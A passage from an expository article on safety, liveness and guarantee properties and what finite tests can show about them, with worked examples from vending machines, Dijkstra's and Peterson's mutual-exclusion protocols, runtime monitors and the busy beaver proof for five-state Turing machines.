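# Safety and liveness properties, and what finite tests can and cannot show about them

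## Executions, requirements and what a test can observe

Safety properties and liveness properties are the two basic kinds of requirement on what a computer program does over time. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that a cash machine never pays out without a correct PIN. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a backup eventually finishes. Leslie Lamport (1977) drew the distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) completed its mathematical definition in *Defining Liveness*. Both papers concern concurrent programs, in which several processes run at the same time, but the definitions apply to any program.

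The distinction matters for testing because a tester watches a program only for a limited time. If something bad happens in that time, the tester knows that the program violates a safety property. If nothing bad happens, the program may still violate the property later. If a result should come "eventually", the tester cannot show a violation by waiting, even for a long time, because the result may still arrive after the tester gives up. The same limits apply when developers train AI coding agents by rewarding them for passing tests.

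### A vending machine, state by state

*Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), a textbook on the automatic checking of system designs, uses a beverage vending machine as one of its examples. The buyer puts in a coin and gets either a soda or a beer, with no control over which. The machine is simple enough to describe completely.

A *state* is everything that an observer records about the machine at one moment. Four states are enough here: *idle* (nothing happens), *coin* (a coin drops in), *soda* and *beer* (a drink comes out). An *execution* is the whole infinite sequence of states that the machine passes through, such as idle, coin, soda, idle, coin, beer, and so on. Real machines and programs can stop, so Alpern and Schneider treat a run that stops as repeating its last state forever, which gives every run the same mathematical form. If the machine breaks down after its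 first sale, the execution is idle, coin, soda, then idle forever.

A *prefix* is a finite initial part of an execution, such as idle, coin, soda. Nobody ever observes more than a prefix of an execution.

A *property* is a set of executions. For example, the requirement "drinks never outnumber coins" corresponds to the set of all infinite sequences in which, at every point, at least as many coins have gone in as drinks have come out. A run meets the requirement if it belongs to this set. The set also contains sequences that this particular machine never produces. One is an endless sequence of coins with no drinks, which belongs to the set because drinks never outnumber coins in it.

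A requirement can refer only to what the observer records. Baier and Katoen describe a second vending machine with two selection buttons, one of which it blocks at random after each coin. It works differently inside from the first machine, but if the observer records only coins and drinks, the two machines have exactly the same possible sequences, so no property over that record can distinguish them. To express a requirement about the blocked button, the observer has to add the button to the state.

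### Where the two classes came from

Safety and liveness generalize two earlier ideas about programs meant to take an input, compute and stop. In 1967 Robert Floyd published a method for proving both. *Partial correctness* means that if a program starts with a proper input and stops, its output is correct. *Termination* means that it does stop. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he started writing algorithms for several simultaneous processes in 1973 and quickly found that they were easy to get wrong. Floyd's paper suggested a way to prove them correct, but few of these algorithms were supposed to terminate. For example, software that shares a printer among several users has no final output and should not stop.

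In the 1977 paper, Lamport generalized partial correctness and termination. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". Partial correctness is one safety property (the program will not stop with a wrong output), and termination is one liveness property. Lamport took the names from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent systems, where both words have different technical meanings.

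For seven years, neither safety nor liveness had a rigorous definition. Lamport defined safety in 1984, in the notes of an advanced course on distributed systems. Alpern and Schneider defined liveness in 1985 and gave a slightly broader definition of safety.

### The definitions

In the formulas, $S$ is the set of states, $S^*$ ("S star") is the set of all finite sequences of states, and $S^\omega$ ("S omega") is the set of all infinite ones. An execution is $\sigma$ (sigma), and $\sigma_i$ ("sigma sub i") is its first $i$ states. A finite sequence is $\alpha$ (alpha), and an infinite one is $\beta$ (beta). Two sequences side by side mean the first followed by the second. The symbol $\in$ means "in", $\forall$ "for every", $\exists$ "there is", $\Rightarrow$ "implies", $\geq$ "at least", $\models$ "satisfies", and $\not\models$ "does not satisfy".

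A property $P$ is a **safety property** if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \ \sigma \not\models P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i \geq 0:\ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P$$

In words, if an infinite sequence $\sigma$ does not satisfy $P$, then for some $i \ge 0$, no infinite sequence that begins with the first $i$ states of $\sigma$ satisfies $P$. Every violation therefore becomes irreversible after finitely many states. Suppose the vending machine goes through the states idle, coin, soda, soda. It has dispensed two drinks for one coin, and later coins cannot change the fact that drinks once outnumbered coins. A prefix like this *refutes* the property.

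A property $P$ is a **liveness property** if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*:\ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \models P$$

$P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence alpha can be followed by some infinite sequence beta so that the whole sequence satisfies $P$. Whatever has happened so far, things can still turn out well. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero on this in a footnote, "While there's life there's hope." An example is "The machine delivers beer infinitely often." After a million sodas in a row, the machine could still deliver only beer from then on, and the whole execution would satisfy the property.

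Alpern and Schneider also argue that no reasonable definition of liveness could be wider. If some finite sequence has no continuation that satisfies a proposed liveness property, then reaching the end of that sequence is an irreparable bad event, and the property is at least partly a safety property. The argument rests on intuition about the phrase "bad thing", and they say that nobody should hope to prove such a definition correct.

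The bad event that a safety property forbids happens at an identifiable moment, but the good event that a liveness property requires may not. For example, no particular beer makes "beer infinitely often" true. The only property in both classes is the trivial one that every sequence satisfies, because every other safety property has a refuting prefix and no liveness property has one. Many requirements belong to neither class. Baier and Katoen give the example of a machine that must deliver three sodas first and beer infinitely often afterwards, which is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be written as such a conjunction.

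Testing calls for a third class. A property $P$ is a **guarantee property**, or co-safety property, if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \ \sigma \models P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i \geq 0:\ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \models P$$

A property $P$ is a guarantee property if, for every infinite sequence sigma that satisfies $P$, there is a number $i \geq 0$ such that the first $i$ states of sigma followed by any infinite sequence beta also satisfy $P$. This is the safety formula with "satisfies" and "does not satisfy" exchanged. "The machine delivers a beer sooner or later" is a guarantee property because the first beer confirms it, whatever happens afterwards. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) remark in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that this class could also be seen as a formal version of Lamport's "something must happen". That reading has some merit because it separates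 two properties that are both liveness properties by the 1985 definition. A tester who waits long enough may confirm "a beer sooner or later", but can never confirm "beer infinitely often".

Sources define safety differently, which can confuse readers. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, considers only requirements that do not depend on how many times in a row a state repeats, and uses a simpler definition of safety suited to them. Alpern and Schneider make no such restriction. The coin count above fits only their definition, because a repeated *soda* state counts as a second soda. If the state stored running totals of coins and drinks, the requirement would not depend on repetition and would fit both definitions.

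### Six everyday requirements

- *The cash machine never pays out without a correct PIN for that withdrawal.* Safety. Baier and Katoen use a similar rule to show that a safety property can depend on history: a snapshot of the machine paying out does not reveal whether the PIN came first, but the prefix does.
- *The server answers every request within two seconds.* Also safety, although it sounds like a promise of something good. If the state includes a clock, there is a definite bad event, namely the clock passing the two-second mark with the request still open.
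- *The server answers every request eventually.* Liveness. Dropping the deadline moves the requirement into the other class.
- *The nightly backup eventually finishes.* Liveness, and a guarantee property as well, as long as the state includes a mark that the backup has finished.
- *The app starts with the microphone off.* Safety and guarantee at once. The first state settles it either way.
- *The sorting routine finishes, and the list is in order when it does.* This is neither safety nor liveness. A routine that finishes with a jumbled list is past repair, so the property is not liveness. A routine that runs forever violates the property without any point of no return, so it is not safety. It is a guarantee property, because finishing with an ordered list confirms it.

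The third requirement is useful even though no customer waits forever. Lamport concedes in his 2025 book that a program certain to terminate might still take a billion years. But proving that a program eventually terminates is easier than proving that it terminates by a deadline, and a program that never terminates misses every deadline. Baier and Katoen add that an algorithm can easily satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. For example, an unplugged vending machine never gives away a free drink, and only a requirement of progress rules it out.

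### What a test can settle

Here, a *test* is a finite set of finite prefixes plus a verdict. The tester runs the program a finite number of times, stops watching each run at some point, and applies a rule that turns the recorded prefixes into "pass" or "fail". For example, a tester might insert ten coins into the vending machine, wait ten seconds after each, and record a pass if ten drinks came out.

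A test's verdict comes from a written rule, so it can differ from what the prefixes establish. Whether a prefix refutes or confirms a requirement depends only on the prefix and the requirement, not on the verdict. The rule above gives a pass even if the machine hands out a drink before the first coin and later takes a coin without giving a drink, though that prefix refutes "drinks never outnumber coins". The rule also gives a fail if the tenth drink takes eleven seconds, though that prefix does not refute "every coin eventually brings a drink".

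A prefix confirms a property if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the property, and refutes it if no continuation does. Otherwise the matter is open. Amjad and colleagues insist on still considering infinite executions, because the system's behaviour remains infinite even though the observation of it is finite. They treat an open case as one that has no answer yet, rather than as a third kind of truth.

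Sorting properties by which answers a prefix can ever give yields four clear cases:

| What a finite prefix can do | Kind of property | Vending machine example |
|---|---|---|
| Refute only | Safety | Drinks never outnumber coins |
| Confirm only | Guarantee | A beer comes out sooner or later |
| Refute or confirm | Anything settled within a fixed number of steps | A coin drops in within the first ten states |
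| Neither | Liveness without a confirming moment | Every coin is eventually followed by a drink |

No prefix, however long, can show whether an execution meets the requirement in the last row. Any prefix of the vending machine's execution can continue with coins forever and no more drinks, which violates the requirement. It can also continue with coin, soda, coin, soda forever, which satisfies the requirement because every coin, including all the earlier ones, has a later drink. Amjad and colleagues give the same argument for "every request is eventually acknowledged" and conclude that no program monitoring a system as it runs could ever be of use for that requirement.

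Some requirements match none of the rows. Every success of the sorting routine can be confirmed from a prefix, but a failure can be refuted from one only if the routine finishes with a jumbled list. A beer among the first three drinks refutes "three sodas first, then beer infinitely often", but no prefix can confirm that requirement.

The table also assumes that the tester knows nothing about how the program works. "No prefix refutes it" means that some continuation in $S^\omega$ would satisfy the property, whether or not this program could produce it. Lamport makes this point in the 2025 book with the requirement that a variable $x$ eventually equals 42. No finite part of a run refutes it, but someone who has the program's description can often tell, without looking at any run, that $x$ never reaches 42.

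### One run and every run

Everything in the table concerns a single execution. Developers usually want to know about the program, and a program has many possible executions. They differ with the input, with the *schedule* (the order in which the processes take their steps), and sometimes with internal choices like the vending machine's choice of drink. By Alpern and Schneider's definition a program has a property if all its possible executions are in the set:

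$$\Pi \subseteq P$$

Here $\Pi$, read "capital pi", is the set of executions that the program can produce, and $\subseteq$ reads "is a subset of".

A program violates $P$ if even one of its executions falls outside $P$, so a prefix that refutes a safety property for one run also refutes it for the program. Confirming a property for one run does not confirm it for the program. If an administrator watches Tuesday's backup finish, that confirms only that Tuesday's run finishes. Wednesday's run, with a fuller disk or a slower network, is a different execution and might not finish. The same limit applies even to requirements that can be settled in a few steps. A tester who sees the app start once with the microphone off knows whether that start met the requirement, but knows nothing conclusive about starts with other settings. Tests can therefore confirm a claim about the program only if they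 cover every possible execution.

Tests usually cannot cover every possible execution. Lamport wrote in 1977 that exhaustive testing of multiprocess programs is impossible because they have too many possible execution sequences. For a single input, two processes that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 orders. A third process of the same length raises the count above five trillion.

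Liveness adds a difficulty that longer testing cannot remove, as an example from Baier and Katoen shows. One program picks an arbitrary whole number $k$, takes $k$ steps, and then reaches its goal. Another program loops forever and never reaches it. The property "the goal is eventually reached" is true of every execution of the first program and false of the second. But every finite prefix of the loop is also a prefix of some execution of the first program, with a large enough $k$, so even after watching the loop for a year, a tester has a record that the first program could have produced.

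## Two processes must never enter together: refuting a safety property

Suppose two processes share a printer. If both print at the same time, the pages come out jumbled. The part of each process that uses the printer is its *critical section*, and *mutual exclusion* requires that the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. This is a safety property, and the bad event is any state in which both processes are in their critical sections. Dijkstra's *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965) works through several failed attempts at mutual exclusion before giving a correct solution. One of these failures shows how a short prefix can refute a safety property, and how easily a tester can miss that prefix.

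### A protocol with a gap

Call the processes A and B. Each has a flag in shared memory that both can read. Dijkstra assumes that reading or changing a flag is a single indivisible step, but assumes nothing about how fast the processes run relative to each other. Each process repeats four steps:

1. Wait until the other process's flag is down.
2. Raise your own flag.
3. Print.
4. Lower your own flag and do other work.

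While A prints, its flag is up, so B waits at step 1. The protocol therefore gives some protection. The fault lies in the gap between reading the other flag and raising one's own. The following order of steps puts both processes inside:

| Step | A's flag | B's flag | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | down | down | nobody |
| A reads B's flag and finds it down | down | down | nobody |
| B reads A's flag and finds it down | down | down | nobody |
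| A raises its flag | up | down | nobody |
| A starts printing | up | down | A |
| B raises its flag | up | up | A |
| B starts printing | up | up | A and B |

B does not read A's flag again before printing, because it has already passed step 1.

These seven states form a prefix that refutes mutual exclusion for this run, and therefore for the protocol. Even if A finishes next and the two processes take turns from then on, every continuation still has both processes inside at the seventh state. In the notation of the safety definition, $\sigma_7\beta \not\models P$ for every infinite sequence $\beta$.

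### Runs that pass

Most runs of this protocol show no collision, because the processes collide only if both read the flags before either has raised its own. Suppose each process tries to print once a second, at a random moment, and raises its flag one microsecond after reading the other's. If printing takes longer than a microsecond, the processes collide about twice in a million seconds, or roughly once every six days. A day-long test would miss the fault about five times in six.

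A fault of this kind contributed to the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to 50 million people. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the fault was in XA/21, the GE Energy system that the Ohio utility FirstEnergy used to manage its grid. A coding error let two processes get write access to the same data structure at the same time. When they did, they corrupted the data, and the alarm program went into an infinite loop. The operators did not know their alarms had stopped, and failed to notice that three high-voltage lines had shut down after sagging into trees.

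The window for the collision lasted milliseconds. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours, or about 340 years, without the bug appearing. Engineers took about eight weeks to find it, and they reproduced the crash only by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms.

A tester might hope to avoid relying on luck by trying every order of steps. If each process takes $n$ steps, an order is a choice of which $n$ of the $2n$ positions belong to A, so the number of orders is

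$$\binom{2n}{n} = \frac{(2n)!}{n!\,n!}$$

The left side reads "$2n$ choose $n$", and $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. For $n = 10$ the formula gives the 184,756 orders mentioned earlier. For $n = 20$ it gives 137,846,528,820, and trying them all at a thousand runs a second would take more than four years. Each additional step per process multiplies the number of orders by almost four. At $n = 30$, which is still a very short program, trying every order would take more than 3,700 years even at a million runs a second.

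The tester usually cannot choose the order, because the operating system's scheduler chooses it. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) notes that the scheduler is typically either unavailable to testers or itself a black box. Several test methods for concurrent programs therefore modify the program or the scheduler to control the order, much as GE's engineers did with their delays.

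### Dijkstra's dictum and a sharper version

Dijkstra (1969) made the best-known remark about the limits of testing in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His argument was about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ possible pairs, about 18 million billion, and one multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of showing convincingly that such a device is correct is to use knowledge of its internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

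This argument depends on the number of cases. *Structured programming*, another text by Dijkstra, equates the number of different inputs with the number of different computations. That is right for the multiplier but wrong for the printer protocol, which has no input but still has an enormous number of possible computations because the schedule varies.

Torabi Dashti and Basin give an argument that does not depend on counting. They describe a system by the set of behaviours that it can show. A *prohibition* is a requirement that a system cannot come to violate by losing behaviours. Mutual exclusion is a prohibition: if a system never has both processes inside, then a system with only some of the same behaviours never does either. In fact every property, in the sense of a set of executions, yields a prohibition on programs, because $\Pi \subseteq P$ stays true when $\Pi$ shrinks. (The opposite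 kind of requirement, an *obligation*, demands that the system be able to show certain behaviours.)

A black-box tester records some of a system's behaviours and knows nothing else about it. The record is therefore compatible with every system that can show at least those behaviours, including systems that also misbehave in ways the tester has not seen. Torabi Dashti and Basin call this the indistinguishability condition. The most extreme of these systems is the "chaos" system, which can show every behaviour whatsoever. It gives a short proof that no test confirms a prohibition:

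- Take any prohibition that at least one system violates.
- The chaos system must violate it too. Otherwise every system would satisfy it, because removing behaviours from the chaos system can produce any other system.
- The chaos system could have produced any record that a tester might obtain. Every record is therefore compatible with a violation.

The proof holds for a record of any size. A tester could run infinitely many tests, and even happen to record everything the system can do, and still be unable to tell that the record was complete. Torabi Dashti and Basin therefore sharpen the dictum to say that testing can show the presence of behaviours but never their absence, even with infinitely many tests.

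A circuit that multiplies two one-bit numbers has only four possible inputs, so the number of cases is not an obstacle, as it is in Dijkstra's argument. But correct answers for all four inputs do not rule out a wrong answer on a fifth trial, unless the tester knows that the circuit always gives the same answer to the same input. If the tester knows this about the 27-bit multiplier, each pair of numbers needs only one trial, but there are still far too many pairs to test. Concurrent programs usually present both difficulties, because they have too many cases to test and can give different results for the same input.

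Nobody seriously believes that printer software might do anything at all, as the chaos system can, but this confidence comes from knowing how people design such software, not from the test results. Torabi Dashti and Basin accept that testers can draw stronger conclusions by adding assumptions, and they point out that testers already rely on determinism in everyday work, usually without saying so. But determinism is itself a prohibition (never two different outputs for the same input), so black-box tests cannot confirm it. Their theory also does not cover probabilistic guarantees. Three million hours without a failure are good evidence that failures are rare under similar conditions, but they could not show that the XA/21 had no such bug.

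Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that if a tester can observe only finitely many prefixes, the properties that tests can refute are exactly the safety properties. They also describe a test procedure that will find a violation if one exists, provided every possible observation eventually occurs and an algorithm can recognize the ones that refute the requirement. The procedure is impractical, and it never ends if the system is correct.

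### Peterson's algorithm and an invariance proof

Unum doubted that more testing would have revealed the XA/21 bug. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International complained to The Register that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build robust software. Some of that research is about proofs, which can confirm a safety property because they use the program's text.

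The obvious repair to the faulty protocol is to swap its first two steps, so that each process raises its own flag before reading the other's. Dijkstra shows that mutual exclusion then holds, but that the processes can block each other. If both raise their flags before either reads, both wait forever. Every test for mutual exclusion would still pass. A program that does nothing would also pass, unless its idle state already breaks the rule. Lamport recommends checking liveness properties too, partly because a mistake in describing a program can rule out the behaviours in which it would break a safety property, and a liveness check can expose that mistake.

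In another of Dijkstra's attempts, a process that finds the other's flag up lowers its own and tries again. Dijkstra compares this to two people who get cut off on the telephone, redial at the same moment and both find the line busy. People soon get through, but two identical machines might keep colliding forever. Dijkstra therefore requires that the processes eventually decide which enters first. He also requires that a process that stops well outside its critical section does not block the other.

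Dijkstra credits the Dutch mathematician Th. J. Dekker with the first correct solution. In 1981 Gary Peterson published a shorter one. It uses the two flags and a shared variable called *turn*, whose value is either A or B. Process A repeats these steps, and B does the same with the names exchanged:

1. Raise A's flag.
2. Set *turn* to B.
3. Wait until B's flag is down or *turn* is A.
4. Print.
5. Lower A's flag and do other work.

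If both processes arrive together, each sets *turn*, and the second value replaces the first. Suppose A sets it to B and then B sets it to A. Now *turn* is A, so A enters and B waits.

Lamport's 1977 paper gives a method for proving that the two processes are never inside together. The method is to find an *inductive invariant*, a statement about the state that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. Such a statement is true in every state of every execution.

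At any moment a process is in one of four positions. It is *outside* before step 1, *flagged* between steps 1 and 2, *waiting* at step 3, or *inside* while it prints. For simplicity, assume that a waiting process reads the other flag and *turn* in a single step. (The algorithm also works if it reads them separately, but the proof is longer.) The invariant has three parts:

- **Flags:** a process's flag is up exactly when the process is flagged, waiting or inside.
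- **Turn:** if one process is inside and the other is waiting, *turn* is the name of the process inside.
- **Exclusion:** the processes are not both inside.

At the start, both processes are outside and both flags are down, so all three parts are true. It remains to check the steps. A and B are symmetrical, so the four steps of A are enough:

- *A raises its flag.* A goes from outside to flagged, and its flag is up as required. The other two parts concern only processes that are waiting or inside, so they stay true.
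- *A sets* turn *to B.* A is now waiting. If B is inside, *turn* has the value that the turn part requires.
- *A enters.* A can enter only if B's flag is down or *turn* is A. If B were inside, B's flag would be up and *turn* would be B, by the first two parts of the invariant, so A could not enter. B is therefore not inside, and exclusion stays true. If B is waiting, its flag is up, so A can have entered only because *turn* is A. That is what the turn part requires.
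- *A lowers its flag.* A is outside again with its flag down, and all three parts stay true.

Mutual exclusion therefore holds in every state of every execution. The proof does not check the possible orders one by one, so it holds whether there are 184,756 or 138 billion of them, and however many times the processes print.

The proof fails without the turn part. Exclusion is true in a state where A is inside, B is waiting and *turn* is B, but B's next step would make it false. No execution reaches this state, but exclusion alone does not rule it out. In the 2024 retrospective, Lamport makes the general point that every step must preserve an inductive invariant, even a step from a state that the program can never reach. Much of the work in such a proof is therefore finding the additional statements. No such statements exist for the faulty protocol, because one of its executions reaches a state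 with both processes inside.

The method also applies beyond mutual exclusion. Lamport observed in 1977 that any safety property can be turned into an invariant by adding variables to the program, such as running totals of coins and drinks for the vending machine. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) formally explained why safety properties need invariance arguments, while liveness properties need a different kind of proof.

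An invariance proof is reliable only if its description of the machine is accurate. The proof above assumes that when a process raises its flag, the other process can see it immediately. Many modern processors delay writes to shared memory and carry out later reads first. On such a processor, a direct transcription of Peterson's algorithm can let both processes enter together, unless the programmer adds instructions that enforce the order. Tests on the real machine can reveal such a wrong assumption.

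### Monitors that stop a program

A program violates a safety property at a definite moment, so it can sometimes be stopped just before. A *monitor* is a mechanism that follows a program as it runs and halts it if the next step would break a rule.

Alpern and Schneider had already described safety properties using automata, simple machines that read a program's states one after another. Their automaton for mutual exclusion has a single state of its own and accepts any program state except one in which both processes are inside. If it reads such a state, it has no permitted move and rejects the execution. A monitor could run this automaton alongside the two processes and halt them before the forbidden state occurs.

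Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterized the policies that monitors of this kind can enforce. As Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result, only safety properties qualify. This is because a monitor has to act on a prefix. Suppose that a monitor stops every execution that would violate a property and never stops one that would satisfy it. The monitor stops each violating execution after some prefix, and it would also stop every other execution that begins with that prefix, because it would have seen the same states. Since the monitor never stops an execution that would satisfy the property, none of these executions can satisfy it. Every violation therefore has a prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

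Halting a server cannot enforce "the server answers every request eventually", because the open requests would then never get an answer. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce "the server answers every request within two seconds", because the deadline still passes after the server is halted. Torabi Dashti and Basin identify another obstacle, computability. To refute a property, a tester needs a procedure that eventually recognizes a bad prefix, even if it runs forever on a good one. A monitor needs a definite answer every time, because it must either stop the program or let it continue. A tester with an algorithm can therefore refute every property that a monitor can enforce, but the reverse is false.

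A variation on one of their examples shows the gap between refuting a requirement and enforcing it. Suppose a program prints the names of other programs but must never print the name of one that halts. If it does, a tester can refute the requirement by running the named program until it halts. Before letting a name appear, a monitor would have to know whether the named program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

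If the requirement is reversed, the program may print only the names of programs that halt. A tester who sees a wrong name may run the named program forever without learning that the name is wrong. But a monitor can hold back each name until it has detected that the named program has halted. If the named program never halts, the monitor waits forever and the wrong name never appears. Torabi Dashti and Basin call this weak enforcement, because the monitor may stall the monitored program instead of stopping it.

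## Will the program ever stop? The busy beaver search

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but people can settle the question for particular programs. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó started a contest to find how long a very small program can run before it stops. For Turing machines with five states, the answer is 47,176,870 steps. To prove this, researchers had to show that more than 133 million other machines never stop, which they could not do just by running them.

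### Five states and a tape

A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. Its head rests on one cell, and the machine is in one of a few *states*, which have letters as names. At each step the machine reads the cell under its head and looks up an instruction in a fixed table. The instruction gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a state to go to. If the table has no instruction for that state and symbol, the machine halts. Every run in the contest starts in state A on a tape of zeros. This is the table of the five-state machine that runs longest before it halts:

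| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989. It halts when it reads a 0 in state E. It first enters state E after six steps, but the cell holds a 1, so it keeps running. It does not read a 0 in that state until step 47,176,870.

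A full description of the machine's situation consists of the letter, the position of the head and the contents of the tape. Researchers call this a *configuration*, and it corresponds to a state in Alpern and Schneider's definitions.

The busy beaver number $S(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with $n$ states takes. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó considered the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, and in 1990 predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof of that value, which a large online collaboration completed in 2024.

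### Why waiting does not settle the question

"The machine eventually halts" is a guarantee property, because an observer who sees the machine halt has confirmed it. No observer can refute it just by watching. Let $\alpha$ be the sequence of configurations so far, in none of which the machine has halted, and let $h$ stand for a halted machine. Then

$$\alpha\,h\,h\,h\ldots \models \text{"the machine eventually halts"}$$

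The machine might halt at the next step, so $\alpha$ has a continuation that satisfies the property. This is true of every such $\alpha$, so termination is a liveness property and no prefix refutes it. Running the machine for longer only gives a longer sequence, to which the same argument applies. An observer who gave up on Marxen and Buntrock's machine after 47 million steps would have missed the halt by 176,870 steps.

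As with Lamport's variable that never reaches 42, someone who reads the machine's table may be able to tell that it cannot halt. Watching only the tape and the head cannot show this, because for any run of $t$ steps, some Turing machine with $t+1$ states makes the same moves and then halts. That machine has a separate state for each step and a last state with no instructions.

This imitation needs many states, so it helps to know that a machine has only five. There are finitely many five-state machines, so one of those that halt must run longest. That maximum, $S(5)$, is now known to be 47,176,870 steps, so an observer who sees a five-state machine take one more step knows that it will never halt. But this limit is valid only because someone has already determined by other means whether every other five-state machine halts. No algorithm computes $S(n)$ for every $n$, because such an algorithm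 would solve the halting problem. One could then run any $n$-state machine for $S(n)$ steps and see whether it had halted.

### Sorting 181,385,789 machines

Each of the ten places in a five-state table can hold one of 20 instructions or remain empty, which gives $21^{10}$ tables, or about 16.7 trillion. Most are redundant, so the proof starts with an empty table and adds an instruction only when the machine reaches an empty place. It then considers every way of filling that place, except those that differ only in the names of the states. If a machine never reaches its remaining empty places, a single proof about that machine covers every way of filling them. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

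A series of programs, which the collaboration calls *deciders*, then tried to settle each machine. A decider may answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and it has to give an answer in finite time. Blanchard and colleagues report these results, with four related deciders combined here in the second row:

| What settled the machine | Never halts | Halts |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detector | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
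| Closed sets of configurations | 6,011,759 | 0 |
| Simulation up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

Running the machines was enough for all those that halt. The others needed an argument that covers infinitely many steps.

### A configuration that comes back

The simplest such argument uses a repeated configuration. One of the machines that Blanchard and colleagues use as an illustration has filled seven neighbouring cells with 1s after 20 steps. The rest of the tape is still 0. It then behaves as follows:

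| Steps taken | State | The seven cells | Head on | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | B | 1111111 | third cell | write 0, move left, go to E |
| 21 | E | 1101111 | second cell | write 1, move right, go to C |
| 22 | C | 1101111 | third cell | write 1, move left, go to D |
| 23 | D | 1111111 | second cell | write 1, move right, go to B |
| 24 | B | 1111111 | third cell | same as after step 20 |

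The machine is deterministic, so its next configuration depends only on its present one. If $c_t$ is the configuration after $t$ steps, then $c_{20} = c_{24}$ implies $c_{21} = c_{25}$, and so on, so the machine repeats the same four configurations forever. It could halt only by reading a 1 in state A, and none of these four configurations is in state A.

Twenty-four steps are therefore enough to prove that the machine never halts. This does not contradict the argument that no finite run refutes termination, because the proof also uses the facts that the machine is deterministic and that the configuration includes everything that affects its future. The proof would fail without the second fact, because a program may show the same "Please wait" screen every second while it counts down to finishing.

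Other machines repeat without returning to the same configuration, because the whole pattern moves along the tape. For instance, a machine may keep repeating the same ten steps, each time two cells further to the right, without going back far enough to read anything that would change its behaviour. The loop detector recognizes both kinds, which together make up about 95 percent of the machines that never halt.

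But a loop can begin very late. Skelet #1, a machine named after the online handle of the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Georgiev, takes more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it starts to repeat. At a trillion steps a second, a computer would need about $10^{32}$ years to reach that point. Skelet #1 was one of 13 machines that needed individual proofs.

### A block that grows forever

About six million machines neither halt nor fall into a loop that the detector finds. Many of them keep building larger patterns on the tape. The collaboration settled nearly all of these machines with a more general argument. A small three-state machine is enough to show how it works:

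| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | write 1, move right, go to A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move left, go to B |
| C | halt | write 1, move right, go to A |

This machine builds a block of 1s. In state A it travels right until it passes the end of the block, where it adds a 1 and turns around. In state B it does the same on the left, then goes through state C before heading right again. The block keeps growing, so the machine never repeats a configuration. Each trip across the block is longer than the last, so the machine does not repeat a fixed pattern further along the tape either.

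It would halt if it ever read a 0 in state C. To prove that it never does, consider the set $C$ of all configurations that fit one of these descriptions:

- The tape is all 0s, and the machine is in state A.
- The tape holds one unbroken block of 1s. The machine is in state A, on the block or on the first cell to its right.
- The tape holds one unbroken block of 1s. The machine is in state B, on the block or on the first cell to its left.
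- The tape holds one unbroken block of at least two 1s. The machine is in state C, on the second cell of the block.

The starting configuration is in the set, and every step from a configuration in the set leads to another one in the set. For example, if the machine is in state B just to the left of the block, it writes a 1 there, which makes the block at least two cells long, and moves right onto the second cell in state C. No configuration in the set halts, because in state C the head is always on a 1. The machine therefore stays in the set and never halts.

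The collaboration calls such a set a *closed tape language*. It is an inductive invariant, like the one for Peterson's algorithm, and it works here because "the machine never halts" is a safety property. The set can include configurations that the machine never reaches, and a larger set is often easier to check.

Finding the set is the hard part. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that a finite automaton can recognize. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, and it reads the tape from end to end to determine whether a configuration belongs to the set. The decider of this kind that settled the most machines, 6,005,142, builds the set from short strings of symbols that it finds on the tape. For 17 machines, the collaboration had to use a more powerful kind of automaton that can also keep a count.

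### The Coq proof

In Brady's 1983 solution of the four-state case, programs left some machines unsettled. Brady studied long printouts of their behaviour and was satisfied that none would ever stop. Nobody could check 181 million five-state machines that way, and a mistake about just one could have changed the answer.

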